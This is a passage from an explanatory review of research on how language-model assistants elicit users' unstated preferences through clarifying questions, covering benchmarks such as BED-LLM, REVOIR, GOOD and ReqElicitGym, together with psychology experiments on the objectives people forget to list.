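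The film experiment is closer to an assistant's work because there is no single correct name to guess. OpenAI's o3 model turned the ratings of 200 real users of a film website into paragraphs describing their tastes. A language model then played each user, and the questioner asked it five multiple-choice questions while keeping a list of at least five possible descriptions of the user's tastes. After each answer, the questioner recommended ten films, which the simulated user rated from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations were rated higher than those from plain prompting, although plain prompting was more competitive here than in 20 Questions. The advantage was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model.

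Every film question in BED-LLM included the option "none of the above". Barnaby and colleagues' tool for choosing programs had the same option, but there it still stood for programs on a finite list. In BED-LLM, choosing it shows only that something is missing, not what. The choice goes into the record, and the model can respond by writing descriptions of the user's tastes that fit none of the other options.

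### Why things were harder than animals

Missing hypotheses may explain why the model scored 93 per cent on animals but 64 per cent on things, though several other explanations also fit. "Things" is a much larger category, so the model seems less likely to list the right hypothesis. All six models scored lower on things, by 24 to 39 points.

A target can be missing from the list for most of the game without harm. Suppose the hidden person is Henrik Ibsen, whom the model has not listed. The question "Is this person European?" still narrows the field to a group that includes him, and later lists have to fit the answer. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so the model only has to think of Ibsen near the end.

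The system may also list the right target and then throw it out. If each answer has a 2 per cent chance of seeming improbable for the true target, the target has only a 68 per cent chance of surviving all 19 checks. The risk seems greater for the set of things, which includes professions, events and mythical creatures, because "Is it alive?" has a clearer answer for a yak than for a dragon.

Some games may have ended only because the questions ran out. When the researchers let one model continue to 50 questions, the methods' results drew closer together because most methods eventually solved the easier cases. Wording also matters, because a guess had to match the target's name or a listed alternative exactly. OpenAI's o3 wrote the list of animals, while the list of things came from text on the web, and one language model is probably good at guessing the animals that another would choose.

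We could separate these explanations by recording whether the target ever appeared on the list in each lost game, which a success rate doesn't show. Even if missing names explained the whole gap, they would be a milder problem than a missing feature. Every animal either swims or doesn't, so a question about swimming also narrows down the unlisted animals. But answers about cuisine and price give no information about smell. "Cheap Thai" and "cheap Thai, and nothing that smells" both fit those answers, and if the model never writes the second, no answer will reveal that it is missing.

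### Breaking Bayes' rule on purpose

Adding names in the middle of a game conflicts with Bayes' rule, as Filbry and colleagues explain. Their version of 20 Questions builds on BED-LLM's and updates the list like this:

list at turn k = f(list at turn k − 1) ∪ f(new names)

Here f is the check that removes names contradicted by the answers, and ∪ combines the two sets. Strict Bayesian updating would allow only the first part, so the list could only shrink. A system that updated this way would have to start with every possible animal, and a language model can't write out a probability for each one.

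A new name also needs a probability. Filbry and colleagues have the model score how well each name fits the whole conversation, then rescale the scores to add up to 1. This treats a new name as if it had been on the list from the start, with the same prior probability as the others.

Suppose four lunches remain, each with a probability of 0.25, so the entropy is 2 bits. If the model adds a fifth lunch that fits the conversation equally well, each probability falls to 0.2 and the entropy rises to 2.32 bits, although the user has said nothing new. In OPEN, the user's answers could never increase uncertainty about the ten weights, but here adding a possibility increases uncertainty immediately. The increase is appropriate if the list was too short, but its size depends on what the model happened to write, not on evidence from the user.

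BED-LLM calculates a question's expected information gain as though it would update its current list by Bayes' rule, so the score leaves out any names that the answer might prompt the model to add. A question that would lead the model to think of smell for the first time doesn't score any higher for it.

### What newer reasoning models change

Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer. Filbry and colleagues compared models with and without this ability, using 40 of BED-LLM's animals and an invented world of proteins with made-up names. Without reasoning, the models made such poor updates that their final success rates were at least 30 per cent lower than with a correct Bayesian calculation. With reasoning, the results were much closer to the correct calculation, and one model, Gemma-4-31B, stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers.

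BED-LLM's procedure may no longer be necessary. Filbry and colleagues rebuilt it and compared it, in an animal-guessing game, with a single prompt that instructs a reasoning model to list up to ten animals that are still possible and differ on features not yet settled, draft up to ten questions, and ask the one with the highest expected information gain. On three recent models, the prompt matched BED-LLM throughout the game and sometimes beat it.

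The comparison covered only animals, the category where BED-LLM had already done best. More importantly, the new approach gets its hypotheses from the same source as the old one. The prompt tells the model not to consider any animals beyond those it first listed in that turn. Better reasoning makes the model's calculations over its list more accurate and may improve the list too, but the experiment didn't measure the list.

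Poor reasoning can also remove a possibility that was there at the start. In one protein problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose among four listed candidates without running code, and was told not to simulate the experiment. It gave two of them a probability of exactly zero, which no later experiment could have reversed, although the correct values were about 0.16 and 0.26. When it could run code, it gave them 0.15 and 0.27.

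Filbry and colleagues recommend looser systems that leave the updating to the model but still keep an explicit record of its beliefs, partly so that people can inspect those beliefs. This helps with omissions, because someone reading the record might notice that nobody has mentioned smell.

### REVOIR: ask only if the answer should change the action

REVOIR stands for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues base it on assistance games, a mathematical framework in which an assistant and a user want the same outcome but only the user knows what it is.

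REVOIR keeps a few possible intents written in ordinary language, five in one experiment. After each message, a language model proposes intents and can keep or drop earlier ones. The model then scores how well each intent fits the conversation, and the scores become weights. BED-LLM instead treats all the possibilities it keeps as equally likely.

REVOIR then drafts possible actions and questions. It estimates each question's value by simulating users' answers, as described earlier, and asks only if the expected result, after subtracting a penalty for asking, is better than the result of acting now.

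Suppose the lunch assistant has five intents, all for cheap Thai food, and one of them, with a weight of 0.1, adds "nothing pungent". A fish curry scores 0 under that intent and 1 under the other four, while a plain noodle dish scores 0.8 under all five. Ordering the curry immediately has an expected score of 0.9. Asking about smell first leads to curry nine times out of ten and noodles otherwise, which gives an expected score of 0.98, or 0.93 after a 0.05 penalty for asking, so REVOIR asks. If the noodles scored 0.95 under all five intents, asking would give 0.945 after the penalty, and REVOIR would order the noodles without asking. If none of the five intents mentioned smell, it would order the curry without asking.

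REVOIR also allows for users who correct the assistant after it acts. In tests on ambiguous questions, it asked less when corrections were possible, and its combined number of questions and corrections fell, while the other methods' totals rose. Corrections can bring in a feature that the assistant never considered. A manager who sees the planned order can reply, "Not the curry, one of us can't bear the smell." But REVOIR predicts corrections by simulating users from its own list. If smell is not on the list, REVOIR underestimates the risk of acting first, and a correction made after the curry is served comes too late.

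### What the ADAPT scores can show

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a simulated household in which an assistant prepares meals for users with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The score is the percentage of a user's preferences that the finished meal satisfies. REVOIR ran on Llama-3.1-70B with no extra training. One version received other users' preferences as examples in its prompt.

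| Method | Users in the "seen" group | Users in the "unseen" group |
|---|---|---|
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% |

The best rival with extra training was a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions. It satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR with examples also beat an assistant that always asked, by about 6 points.

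REVOIR leaves more than 40 per cent of preferences unsatisfied. Some of them probably never appeared in its list of intents, but that doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The examples in the prompt included the preferences of every simulated user in the "seen" group, yet REVOIR met only 58.8 per cent of that group's preferences. The "seen" group scored 2 points higher than the "unseen" group without examples and 2.8 points higher with them. Having the user's own preferences in the prompt therefore seems to have added less than 1 point, whereas examples of any kind added about 7. This isn't a clean test, because the model may not have copied the right preferences from the prompt into its list of intents.

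Other weaknesses probably account for part of the remainder. REVOIR asked all its questions before it started planning, so unlike the rival methods, it couldn't raise an issue that became apparent only halfway through the cooking. It also looks just one question ahead, so it can miss a question whose benefit depends on a later one. The planner has to satisfy several preferences at once in a simulation with more than 230 objects, so it can fail to act on information it already has. The penalty for asking explains little, since the researchers set it at only 0.0005 per question.

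### GOOD: goals taken from the dialogue

Earlier assistance games usually assume that the user has one fixed goal from a known set. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single goal with a set of goals that can change at any time, and calls the result an open-universe assistance game. A user might begin with "buy cake ingredients", refine it to "vanilla cake for 12", and add "no dairy" after a question. The state of the game includes the shopping cart and the current set of goals, and the reward is the number of active goals the assistant has satisfied.

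Nobody can solve such a game exactly, because the possible goals include anything a person can put into words. Ma and colleagues therefore built an approximation called GOOD (GOals from Open-ended Dialogue), which they do not claim is optimal. After each round of dialogue, a language model reads the latest exchange and the existing goals. It revises the goals, adds new ones, and removes those that now seem unlikely or that the assistant has already achieved. The new goals can include some that the user never stated but that seem to follow from what she said.

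GOOD ranks several alternative sets of goals in one of two ways. The simpler way is to prompt the model to choose the most likely set. The other is a tournament in which the model compares two sets at a time. The winner gets two winning points and the loser gets two losing points. If both sets seem equally likely, each gets a win, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets a loss. A set's score is its winning points divided by its total points, so a set that wins three comparisons and loses one has 6 winning points and 2 losing points, for a score of 0.75.

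The assistant acts on sets that score high enough and have a small enough variance, which measures how uncertain the score is. It also sees the sets that fall short, so it can ask the user about them.

GOOD's rule for pairs that seem equally unlikely can detect when everything on its list is wrong, because every set would then score badly. The rule would probably miss the smell problem, because "cheap Thai" is incomplete but still fits the conversation, so a model wouldn't score it badly.

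One of the researchers' tests shows how much the ranking depends on having the correct answer on the list. They took 30 multiple-choice questions and ranked candidate answers as though they were goals. When the candidates were rephrasings of the original choices, so the correct answer was always among them, the tournament picked it every time. A model prompted directly picked it 56 to 63 per cent of the time. When a model generated the candidates from the question alone, the correct answer might not be among them, and the tournament's accuracy fell to 33 per cent, about the same as the other methods.

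The test didn't measure how often the correct answer was missing and how often the tournament passed it over. The questions also had objectively correct answers, so a model could fail because it lacked knowledge of the subject, which is different from lacking information about what a user wants.

The main evaluation covered grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and writing code. Language models played users with written profiles, and another language model graded the results. Ma and colleagues compared GOOD with assistants that saw the full conversation or a summary of it but kept no list of goals. In each domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat these assistants on the task, at a somewhat higher cost per round. This is weaker evidence for GOOD because it had several versions, and so several chances to match the other assistants. GOOD scored much higher for interpretability,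 which is unsurprising because the grading penalised systems that displayed no goals.

### The model's guesses and the user's words

BED-LLM depends most on the possibilities its model can generate, because the user can only answer yes or no, or choose a letter. REVOIR also gets its intents from a language model, but its users reply in sentences, which the model reads before it proposes more. GOOD relies most on what the user says. If the manager mentions that a colleague can't bear strong smells, GOOD can add a goal. The same remark had no effect on the lunch program, which had no way to represent it.

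A language model is good at listing common wants, such as vegetarian food, while the user is a better source for anything peculiar to her situation, if she remembers to mention it. All three systems can therefore miss a concern that is both unusual and unspoken. This includes GOOD, which infers unstated goals, because it relies on a language model to infer them.

### When the user is also a language model

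In all these experiments, language models played the people being questioned. This makes the tests cheap and repeatable, but weak evidence about omissions, because the questioner and the simulated user may have the same gaps.

The film study shows how this can happen. It began with real people's ratings, but o3 wrote the profiles under instructions to cover such things as genres, narrative styles, themes, tones and historical eras. Someone who dislikes long films might have shown it in her ratings, but her profile probably wouldn't mention length. The simulated user answered questions and rated films from that profile, so if the profile and BED-LLM both overlooked length, the ratings wouldn't suffer.

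Choudhury and colleagues ran tests in which the questioner and the user were different models, and BED-LLM kept its advantage. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave REVOIR a model of the user that differed from the simulated user it would face. These setups test whether a system can cope with unexpected answers, but they are weaker evidence about whether anyone would raise an unexpected concern, because different language models learn from much of the same text.

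Human checks have a similar limit. In REVOIR's tests on ambiguous questions, human judgements about accepting an answer agreed with the simulation in 72 of 89 cases. For GOOD, human and machine scores for the assistant's actions correlated at 0.99 on a sample of the shopping tasks and 0.85 on a sample of the robot tasks. But GOOD's human raters judged the results against the same written profiles, so they could not penalise a system for missing something the profile left out. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe testing with real users as an important next step.

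A simulated user can still be a useful test if her profile contains a concern the questioner is unlikely to think of and she reveals it only when a question touches on it. The experimenter can then count how many such concerns the questions uncover. ADAPT partly does this with its hidden preferences, but its score also depends on whether the assistant can cook the meal.

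## ReqElicitGym: how many unstated requirements language models uncover

Clients often ask for software in a sentence or two, and developers interview them to learn the rest. This makes software development a natural place to plant hidden concerns in a simulated user and count how many a questioner finds. In *REQELICITGYM*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) test this skill by having a language model interview a simulated client about a website. They call the client's unstated wants implicit requirements. The interviewer has no fixed list of features, so it can ask about anything it can put into words.

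### How the researchers hid the requirements

Jin and colleagues began with 101 instructions for building websites, taken from an existing benchmark. The sites fall into ten types, including online shops, job boards and dashboards, and each instruction was fairly complete, down to the colours. Three doctoral students with experience of web projects turned each one into three texts:

1. A final specification, which states everything the client wants as a list of short sentences.
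2. An initial request, which keeps the site's main purpose but omits details that an interviewer would typically have to ask about.
3. The implicit requirements, which are whatever the final specification contains and the request omits or leaves vague.

The requests average about 22 words, and each site has about six implicit requirements, 632 in total. Of these, 226 concern interaction (what visitors can do), 204 concern content and 202 concern visual style.

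A language model plays the client, and a separate language model call acts as grader. The interviewer has up to 20 turns, and at each one it asks a question or ends the interview. The grader decides whether the question bears on a requirement that the interviewer hasn't yet found. If it does, the client reveals only that requirement, in a sentence or two. Otherwise, the client politely replies that it does not care. The main score is coverage, the share of a site's implicit requirements that the interviewer finds.

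### A website for stock reports

In one scenario, the client asks for a website that searches for stocks and generates reports. The hidden list has five preferences. Visitors should be able to search by stock code or name, and to choose a report's format and content. Reports should include basic stock information, market trends and financial data. The background should be white and the components navy.

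Jin and colleagues don't print an interview for this site, so I invented one that follows their rules. The interviewer first asks whether the site should cover foreign markets. Nothing on the list concerns markets, so the client politely says it has no preference. The interviewer then asks how visitors should look up a stock and learns about codes and names. Its third question, about what a report should contain, reveals the three kinds of information. It then asks whether visitors need accounts and whether the site should save old reports. The client again has no preference on either, and the interviewer ends the interview.

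The interviewer has found two of the five preferences, for a coverage of 0.4. Its questions did not uncover that visitors should be able to choose the format and content of their reports, or that the client wants white and navy. The developer may well build a site with one fixed report on a grey background.

A second score measures timing. A find at turn i is worth 1 / log₂(i + 1) points: 1 at the first turn, 0.63 at the second, 0.5 at the third and 0.39 at the fifth. The score is the total divided by the highest total possible for that interview. Here the finds came at the second and third turns, so the score is (0.63 + 0.5) / 2.95, or 0.38. If they had come at the fourth and fifth turns, the score would have been 0.28, and a single find at the first turn would have given 0.34. A low timing score can therefore mean that the good questions came late or that there were few.

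### Checking the client and the grader against people

Jin and colleagues used records of 33 interviews with people about software for a hair and nail salon and for a chain of ski resorts. The interviews contained 555 interviewer turns. To check the simulated client, they replayed the interviewer's side and compared what the client disclosed with what the person had disclosed. To check the grader, they compared its judgements with those of experts.

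Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.73 both for the client's disclosures and for the grader's verdicts on relevance. The grader never credited an irrelevant question but missed 9 per cent of the relevant ones. Correcting for those misses would raise a coverage of 0.32 to only about 0.35, so grading errors this small can't explain low scores.

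But the check is narrower than the benchmark. During the replay, the simulated client used human annotations of whether each question was relevant, whereas in the benchmark the grader decides, so errors by the grader and the simulated client can add up. The interviews came from research on teaching students to interview through role-play, so the clients were probably acting. Both products were booking and management systems, which are probably a poor test of how the grader treats questions about colour and layout.

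### What the seven models found

Each model interviewed the client about all 101 sites, once asking its questions directly and once reasoning step by step before each question.

| Model | Turns, direct | Coverage, direct | Turns, with reasoning | Coverage, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 32% | 5.7 | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 19% | 5.5 | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 | 15% | 4.5 | 20% |
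| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 13% | 8.1 | 11% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 | 13% | 4.5 | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 | 11% | 6.9 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 8% | 5.9 | 7% |

Jin and colleagues say the models found fewer than half of the implicit requirements, which understates how much they missed, because even the best model found less than a third. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these scores are for an earlier generation.

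The models found far fewer style requirements than interaction or content requirements. DeepSeek found 48 per cent of the interaction requirements, 46 per cent of the content requirements and 1 per cent of the style requirements. The other models found between 8 and 31 per cent of the interaction and content requirements, and at most about 1 per cent of the style requirements. Coverage also varied by type of site, from 5 per cent for online shops to 27 per cent for dashboards, though the benchmark has only six dashboards.

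Jin and colleagues also report that the effective questions often came late, most clearly with GPT-5.2. Without reasoning, it found less than one requirement per interview on average. Its timing score was 0.09, but for a typical site the score would have been about 0.25 if it had made all its discoveries at the first turn. With reasoning, the score rose to 0.21 even though coverage fell slightly, so the effective questions almost certainly came earlier. Reasoning raised every model's timing score but did not reliably raise coverage.

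The paper also separates questions that probe for new information from questions that clarify something already said, and reports that probing worked better. The figures behind this comparison are hard to rely on, because GPT-5.2's average of 20 turns over 101 sites implies about 2,000 questions, but the paper's breakdown for that model adds up to 437.

### Did the models fail to think of the question or choose not to ask it?

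These models don't lack the vocabulary, as the lunch program did, since any of them can write "What colours would you like?"

The habit of answering instead of asking explains less of what models miss in ReqElicitGym than one might expect, because the instructions tell the model to ask, which should remove most of the pressure to answer. Su and Cardie told models to answer questions, and the models seldom asked for clarification. Most asked even less often when the prompt included relevant Wikipedia passages, although a passage about the subject can't reveal which meaning the user had in mind. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked clarifying questions on 4.9 per cent of ambiguous queries without the passages and 2.4 per cent with them.

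Six of the seven models also stopped early, ending their direct interviews after an average of 4 to 11 of the 20 available turns, although extra questions would not have reduced their coverage. The grader can record only one requirement per question, so Qwen3's four questions could not have covered a site with six requirements even if every question had been relevant. But asking more questions was not enough on its own, since GPT-5.2 used almost all its turns and still found only 13 per cent of the requirements.

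Another possibility is that the models think of good questions but pick the wrong ones. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests only the choice of question, by giving the model a list that always includes a right one. Each problem lacks exactly one necessary fact. In the simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem is to work out how many she has now. The model can ask how many she started with, ask how many she ate, or ask nothing. Only the first question would supply the missing fact.

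The harder problems involve logical rules about an imaginary person, or stacks of blocks whose starting arrangement is partly unknown. The models, which included GPT-4o and o1-preview, chose the right question in more than 80 per cent of the school mathematics problems but in fewer than half of the logic and planning problems. They had trouble choosing even when they could solve the problem once given the missing fact. These can't be failures of imagination, because the right question was among the options listed. The mathematics problems had 3.5 options on average, against 38 for logic and 46 for planning, so longer lists may account for part of the drop. These models are also older than the ones in ReqElicitGym, and logic puzzles are very different from conversations with clients. Still, a model that thought of every possible question could do badly in an interview by choosing poorly among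 them.

There is also evidence that models fail to think of alternatives. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) treats disagreement among answers as a sign that a request is unclear. It compares repeated answers from one model with single answers from five different models. On a benchmark of vague instructions, where annotators had marked 88 per cent as needing clarification, the one-model method flagged 34 per cent and the five-model method flagged 73 per cent. One model's guesses seem to cluster around a single reading, as they did in BED-LLM's guessing game. Yang and colleagues call this observation preliminary, and they report only how many requests each method flagged, not whether those were the right ones. On another benchmark, where half the requests needed clarification, the five-model method flagged 61 per cent, so at least some of those flags were false alarms.

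All of these probably contribute to ReqElicitGym's result. For interaction and content, stopping early and choosing questions poorly explain at least part of the shortfall. Style looks different because models miss almost all of its requirements, however long the interview. Judging by its average number of turns, GPT-5.2 asked about 2,000 questions and uncovered at most two of the 202 style requirements. Colour is such an obvious property of a website that the model probably has it available but leaves it to the designer, which would be a failure to ask. Jin and colleagues could test this by having each model list, after the interview, everything it still doesn't know about the site. If colour appears on the list, the model represented it and chose not to ask.

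### Which gaps matter, and which questions users can answer

ReqElicitGym gives a missed background colour the same weight as a missed search function. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured how much different kinds of missing information matter when a coding agent tries to repair software. GPT-5 rewrote each of 500 real reports of software problems to leave out some kinds of information. Across 700 rewritten reports, the agent succeeded 23.7 per cent of the time, compared with 43.8 per cent with the full reports.

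To find which omissions mattered most, the researchers trained a model to predict success from the kinds of information present, and used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs. Error messages and similar evidence of the failure had the highest mean value, 0.18, followed by details of how to make the repair at 0.10 and a description of the expected behaviour at 0.06. The margins of error overlap, so this order is tentative. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that the information people most often omit isn't the most useful, but the paper is inconsistent on this point. The text lists expected behaviour as missing from 65 per cent of the unclear reports, while the table gives that figure for error information.

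A question about an important gap doesn't help if the user can't answer it. Most people can share an error log, but few can explain the order in which a program's internal components run. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. GPT-5 asked roughly five questions per report, of which 37 per cent were answerable. As the number of questions rose, success levelled off and the answerable share fell.

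They then trained a small model, CLARITI, with rewards for asking important, answerable questions that don't repeat each other or the report. With CLARITI's questions, the agent repaired 36.8 per cent of 250 problems, against 35.6 per cent with GPT-5's and 22.4 per cent with none. The gap between CLARITI and GPT-5 is only three repairs, too small to show that either is better, but CLARITI asked three questions per report instead of five. Without the reward for answerability, the repair rate fell to 24.4 per cent, only slightly higher than with no questions. So an interviewer that uses all 20 turns to raise coverage might serve a real client worse than one that asks a few important, answerable questions.

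### CLAIM: a new dimension for each candidate question

CLAIM is designed to widen the range of questions before choosing one. It starts with the disagreement test described above, in which five different models answer the request. The system groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy of the groups. One differing answer out of five is enough to suggest that the request is unclear. A separate model judges whether the request lacks important information, and another model settles any conflict between that judgment and the disagreement test.

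If the request needs clarification, a language model writes three candidate questions, each about a different dimension, such as location or budget. The model names these dimensions itself instead of choosing them from a fixed list. The system then simulates a user's reply to each question, has the five models answer the request again given that reply, and chooses the question that reduces the entropy most.

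For the lunch program, the ban on repeats would force the model to look beyond cuisine and price for its third question, and it might reach smell. The scoring also helps, because CLAIM's models write new answers after the simulated reply, whereas BED-LLM scores a question against its current list. Suppose CLAIM's five models first split between curry and noodles, and the simulated manager says a colleague can't bear strong smells. If all five then choose noodles, the smell question scores well, although none of the first answers mentioned smell.

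But if all five models initially suggest the same fish curry, the entropy is zero, so no question can score above zero, even if the separate judge decides the request needs clarification.

Yang and colleagues used this procedure to produce about 10,000 training examples for a small model, which asks a single question without running the whole procedure. On three benchmarks, its questions targeted the dimension that the annotators had marked 57, 63 and 64 per cent of the time, compared with 25, 31 and 33 per cent for the untrained model. ClariLM, an earlier method trained on about 120,000 examples, did about as well as CLAIM. Choosing questions by entropy helped, since the share fell from 55 to 43 per cent on one benchmark without that step, in a comparison that left out the last stage of training. The researchers did not test the system without the ban on repeated dimensions, so the gain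 from the ban is unknown.

### U2F: several agents looking for what nobody mentioned

*U2F* (Ye and Liu, 2025) presents a system designed to look directly for unknown unknowns in software work. It has three agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The first restates the problem, drafts an ordinary solution and looks for hidden assumptions in it. The second looks for overlooked possibilities by drawing analogies with other fields, reasoning backwards from the goal and checking its ideas against web searches. The third works the useful ideas into a new plan.

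In Ye and Liu's example, a client wants high-definition cameras because pictures taken at night are blurry. The system suggests that the real problem may be poor lighting, and that brighter lights would also deter criminals. They use "unknown unknown" mainly for a solution that nobody has considered. It must be missing from the project's documents, emerge only through deliberate exploration, change the solution and require more than standard practice to find. An unknown unknown in this sense differs from a preference the user holds and hasn't mentioned, although an overlooked solution can reveal such a preference.

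They tested the system on 218 descriptions of technical work, which language models had written from real programming tasks. The panel that judged the ideas included experienced engineers and software students.

| Method | Unknown unknowns per case | Share the panel approved |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.25 | 22% |
| Request that assigns a professional role | 0.48 | 35% |
| Request that sets out a structured analysis | 0.80 | 48% |
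| U2F | 1.55 | 62% |

Multiplying the two columns gives about one approved idea per case for U2F, compared with 0.4 for the best alternative. Without the exploring agent, the system found 0.75 ideas per case, so the deliberate search accounts for most of the gain.

The evidence is weaker on whether anyone needed the ideas. The panel judged whether they were valid and insightful, but no client said whether they addressed a real concern. U2F lets people correct the agents, but Ye and Liu switched this step off to keep the tests automatic and repeatable. For the office lunch, an agent that compared the meeting room with an aircraft cabin might well think of smell, but somebody would still have to ask the manager whether it matters.

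### What a prewritten list can measure

Every requirement in ReqElicitGym comes from an instruction that somebody wrote, and the students hid only the kinds of detail that interviewers typically have to ask about. The benchmark therefore measures how many foreseeable omissions a model finds. A low score is worrying, since a model that overlooks the format of a report seems unlikely to discover something stranger. A perfect score would be much less informative, because a model could find everything on the students' list and still miss the colleague who can't bear strong smells.

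The list also limits which questions count as good. Suppose an interviewer asks whether blind visitors will use the stock website with a screen reader. A real client might reply that she hadn't thought of it, but that her largest customer employs several blind analysts. The simulated client replies that it doesn't care, and the grader records a wasted turn. Some of GPT-5.2's many unsuccessful questions may have been sensible ones like this. The other measures have the same problem. A CLAIM question about an unmarked dimension counts as wrong, and a repair question counts as unanswerable if the original report doesn't contain the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that real users may know more than they wrote.

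The client never volunteers anything, which makes the interviews comparable because a model can't score well by luck with a talkative client. This also removes the main way an interviewer could learn about something that neither it nor the students had imagined.

Researchers could improve such a benchmark by having people judge the questions that fall outside the list, so that a good unexpected question earns credit. They could also take the hidden requirements from changes that real clients requested after seeing a finished website. Those changes would include wants that both the client and the developer had overlooked at the start, although only those that somebody eventually noticed.

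## Experiments on what people leave out when asked an open question

The simulated client in ReqElicitGym never volunteers anything, but a real client might if the interviewer asked, "Is there anything else?" The question takes one turn, and the interviewer needn't know what is missing. The client, however, has to think of it on the spot. Psychologists distinguish recall, which is producing something from memory, from recognition, which is identifying it on seeing it. "Anything else?" relies on recall, and several experiments have measured how much people fail to recall, even about their own lives.

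### Objectives that people recognise but do not list

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in a decision they knew well. An objective is anything a person wants from a decision, such as good pay or a convenient location. The students then ticked every objective relevant to them on a master list of about 30, and matched the ticked items to the objectives they had already written. A ticked item with no match was one the student recognised but hadn't recalled.

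The researchers ran three versions. In the first, students imagined choosing an MBA course, which they had all recently done. The second used the same decision with executives on a weekend course, who ranked their top ten objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. In the third, students were in the process of choosing a summer internship. They had a week to prepare their lists, and the researchers encouraged them to return to the task several times and consult other people.

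| Decision | People | Objectives ticked as relevant | Already on the person's own list | Recognised only from the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA course, full-time students | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| MBA course, executives | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The paper's abstract says that people omitted nearly half of their objectives, but these averages are between 53 and 56 per cent. The students who had a week to think did no better than the others.

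Many of the omitted objectives were important. In the first study, 10 per cent of the students did not list the objective they ranked highest, and 71 per cent missed at least one of their top five. Among the executives, the figures were 35 and 79 per cent. The internship students rated each objective from 1 to 9. The objectives they had recalled averaged 7.4, and those they had only recognised averaged 6.8. An objective that only five students had ticked averaged 4.7.

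Bond and colleagues found no sign that the students left out objectives because they didn't try hard, since those who wrote the shortest lists did not recognise the most extra objectives. A more serious possibility is that people tick anything on a list that sounds sensible. At the rating stage, the researchers added an invented objective, mentoring other employees, and the students rated it only 2.9. This shows that they rated with care, but they never had the chance to tick the invented objective, so we can't tell how many would have. The high ratings for recognised objectives are better evidence that the ticks were sincere.

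A list can also create a new concern. An assistant that mentions smell might remind the manager of her colleague, or it might make her worry about a lunch that everyone would have enjoyed. The experiments can't separate these two effects. The researchers also acknowledge that the experiments provide no direct evidence that the omissions lead to worse decisions.

One of the researchers, Ralph Keeney, had seen the same problem in a company. In the 1990s he interviewed 12 executives of Seagate Software, which the disc-drive maker Seagate had assembled from about a dozen acquisitions. He spent about an hour asking each one about customers, shareholders and their own ambitions, and later sent each a list of their objectives to correct. Together they named 39 specific objectives. The average executive named 14 of them, and only one named more than half.

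The managers agreed that the combined list described what the company wanted. But no executive individually ticked the objectives that mattered to them, so some that an executive left out may not have mattered to that person. Still, the case suggests that asking more people is a simple way to fill gaps. If the lunch assistant wrote to everyone attending the meeting, the colleague could mention strong smells herself.

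### Prompts that help people list more

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, first asked students why they had missed so much in a decision about buying a poster. Of the 78 who gave usable explanations, about 49 per cent said, in effect, that they had thought too narrowly, and 36 per cent that they hadn't thought hard enough.

The researchers looked for narrow thinking in their 2008 data by sorting the objectives into four categories. In the first study, people recalled 2.60 objectives in the category where they recalled the most, compared with an expected 1.84 if categories made no difference. This comparison overstates the effect because the researchers identified each person's best category after seeing the results, and the best of four categories will usually beat its expected number by luck alone.

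The more useful experiment compared ways of asking 295 business students to add to a list of their objectives for an internship. The students first listed 6.4 objectives each on average, and then received one of six prompts. All the prompts except the simple review began with an explanation that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more with a little extra thought.

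| Prompt | Objectives added, on average | People who added at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add anything you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Explanation, then "add any" | 2.77 | 88% |
| Explanation, then "add at least three" | 3.08 | 87% |
| Explanation, then "add at least six" | 3.90 | 94% |
| Explanation, then "add at least nine" | 4.87 | 87% |
| Explanation, then "add any" under four category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

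Four people in five added nothing in the simple review, which is the closest prompt to "Is there anything else?" The explanation alone raised the average number added about fivefold, apparently because people had believed that their lists were complete. Students rated the extra objectives about as highly as the original ones, at 7.23 on average against 7.28. Even the most demanding prompt produced fewer objectives than the first attempt, so searching again was already yielding less.

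An assistant could use this method without knowing anything about lunches. It might tell the manager that people usually forget roughly half of what matters to them, then ask for three more things.

But the table counts the items students wrote, not the concerns they covered. In another of the 2010 experiments, 158 MBA students listed objectives for choosing a course. Category headings such as "personal costs" raised the average list from 9.2 objectives to 12.7, yet students with and without headings recognised the same average number of further objectives from the master list, 7.9. Some of the extra items probably split one concern into several.

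Headings seemed to work better on a second attempt. Twenty doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic first listed their objectives without help and covered, on average, 9.6 of the 21.9 they later ticked. When they added to the list under headings, they covered another 2.9. They recognised the remaining 9 or so, 43 per cent of the total, only when they saw them.

Seeing examples led students to miss more objectives. Some of the 158 MBA students saw four sample objectives before they began, and they later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who saw no examples. Memory researchers had already found that showing people part of a list can make the rest harder to recall. Three of the four samples concerned reputation or ranking, so a more varied set might do less harm. Still, an assistant that asks, "Is there anything else, such as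 price or delivery time?" may make the manager less likely to think of smell.

### "Something else" and "anything else"

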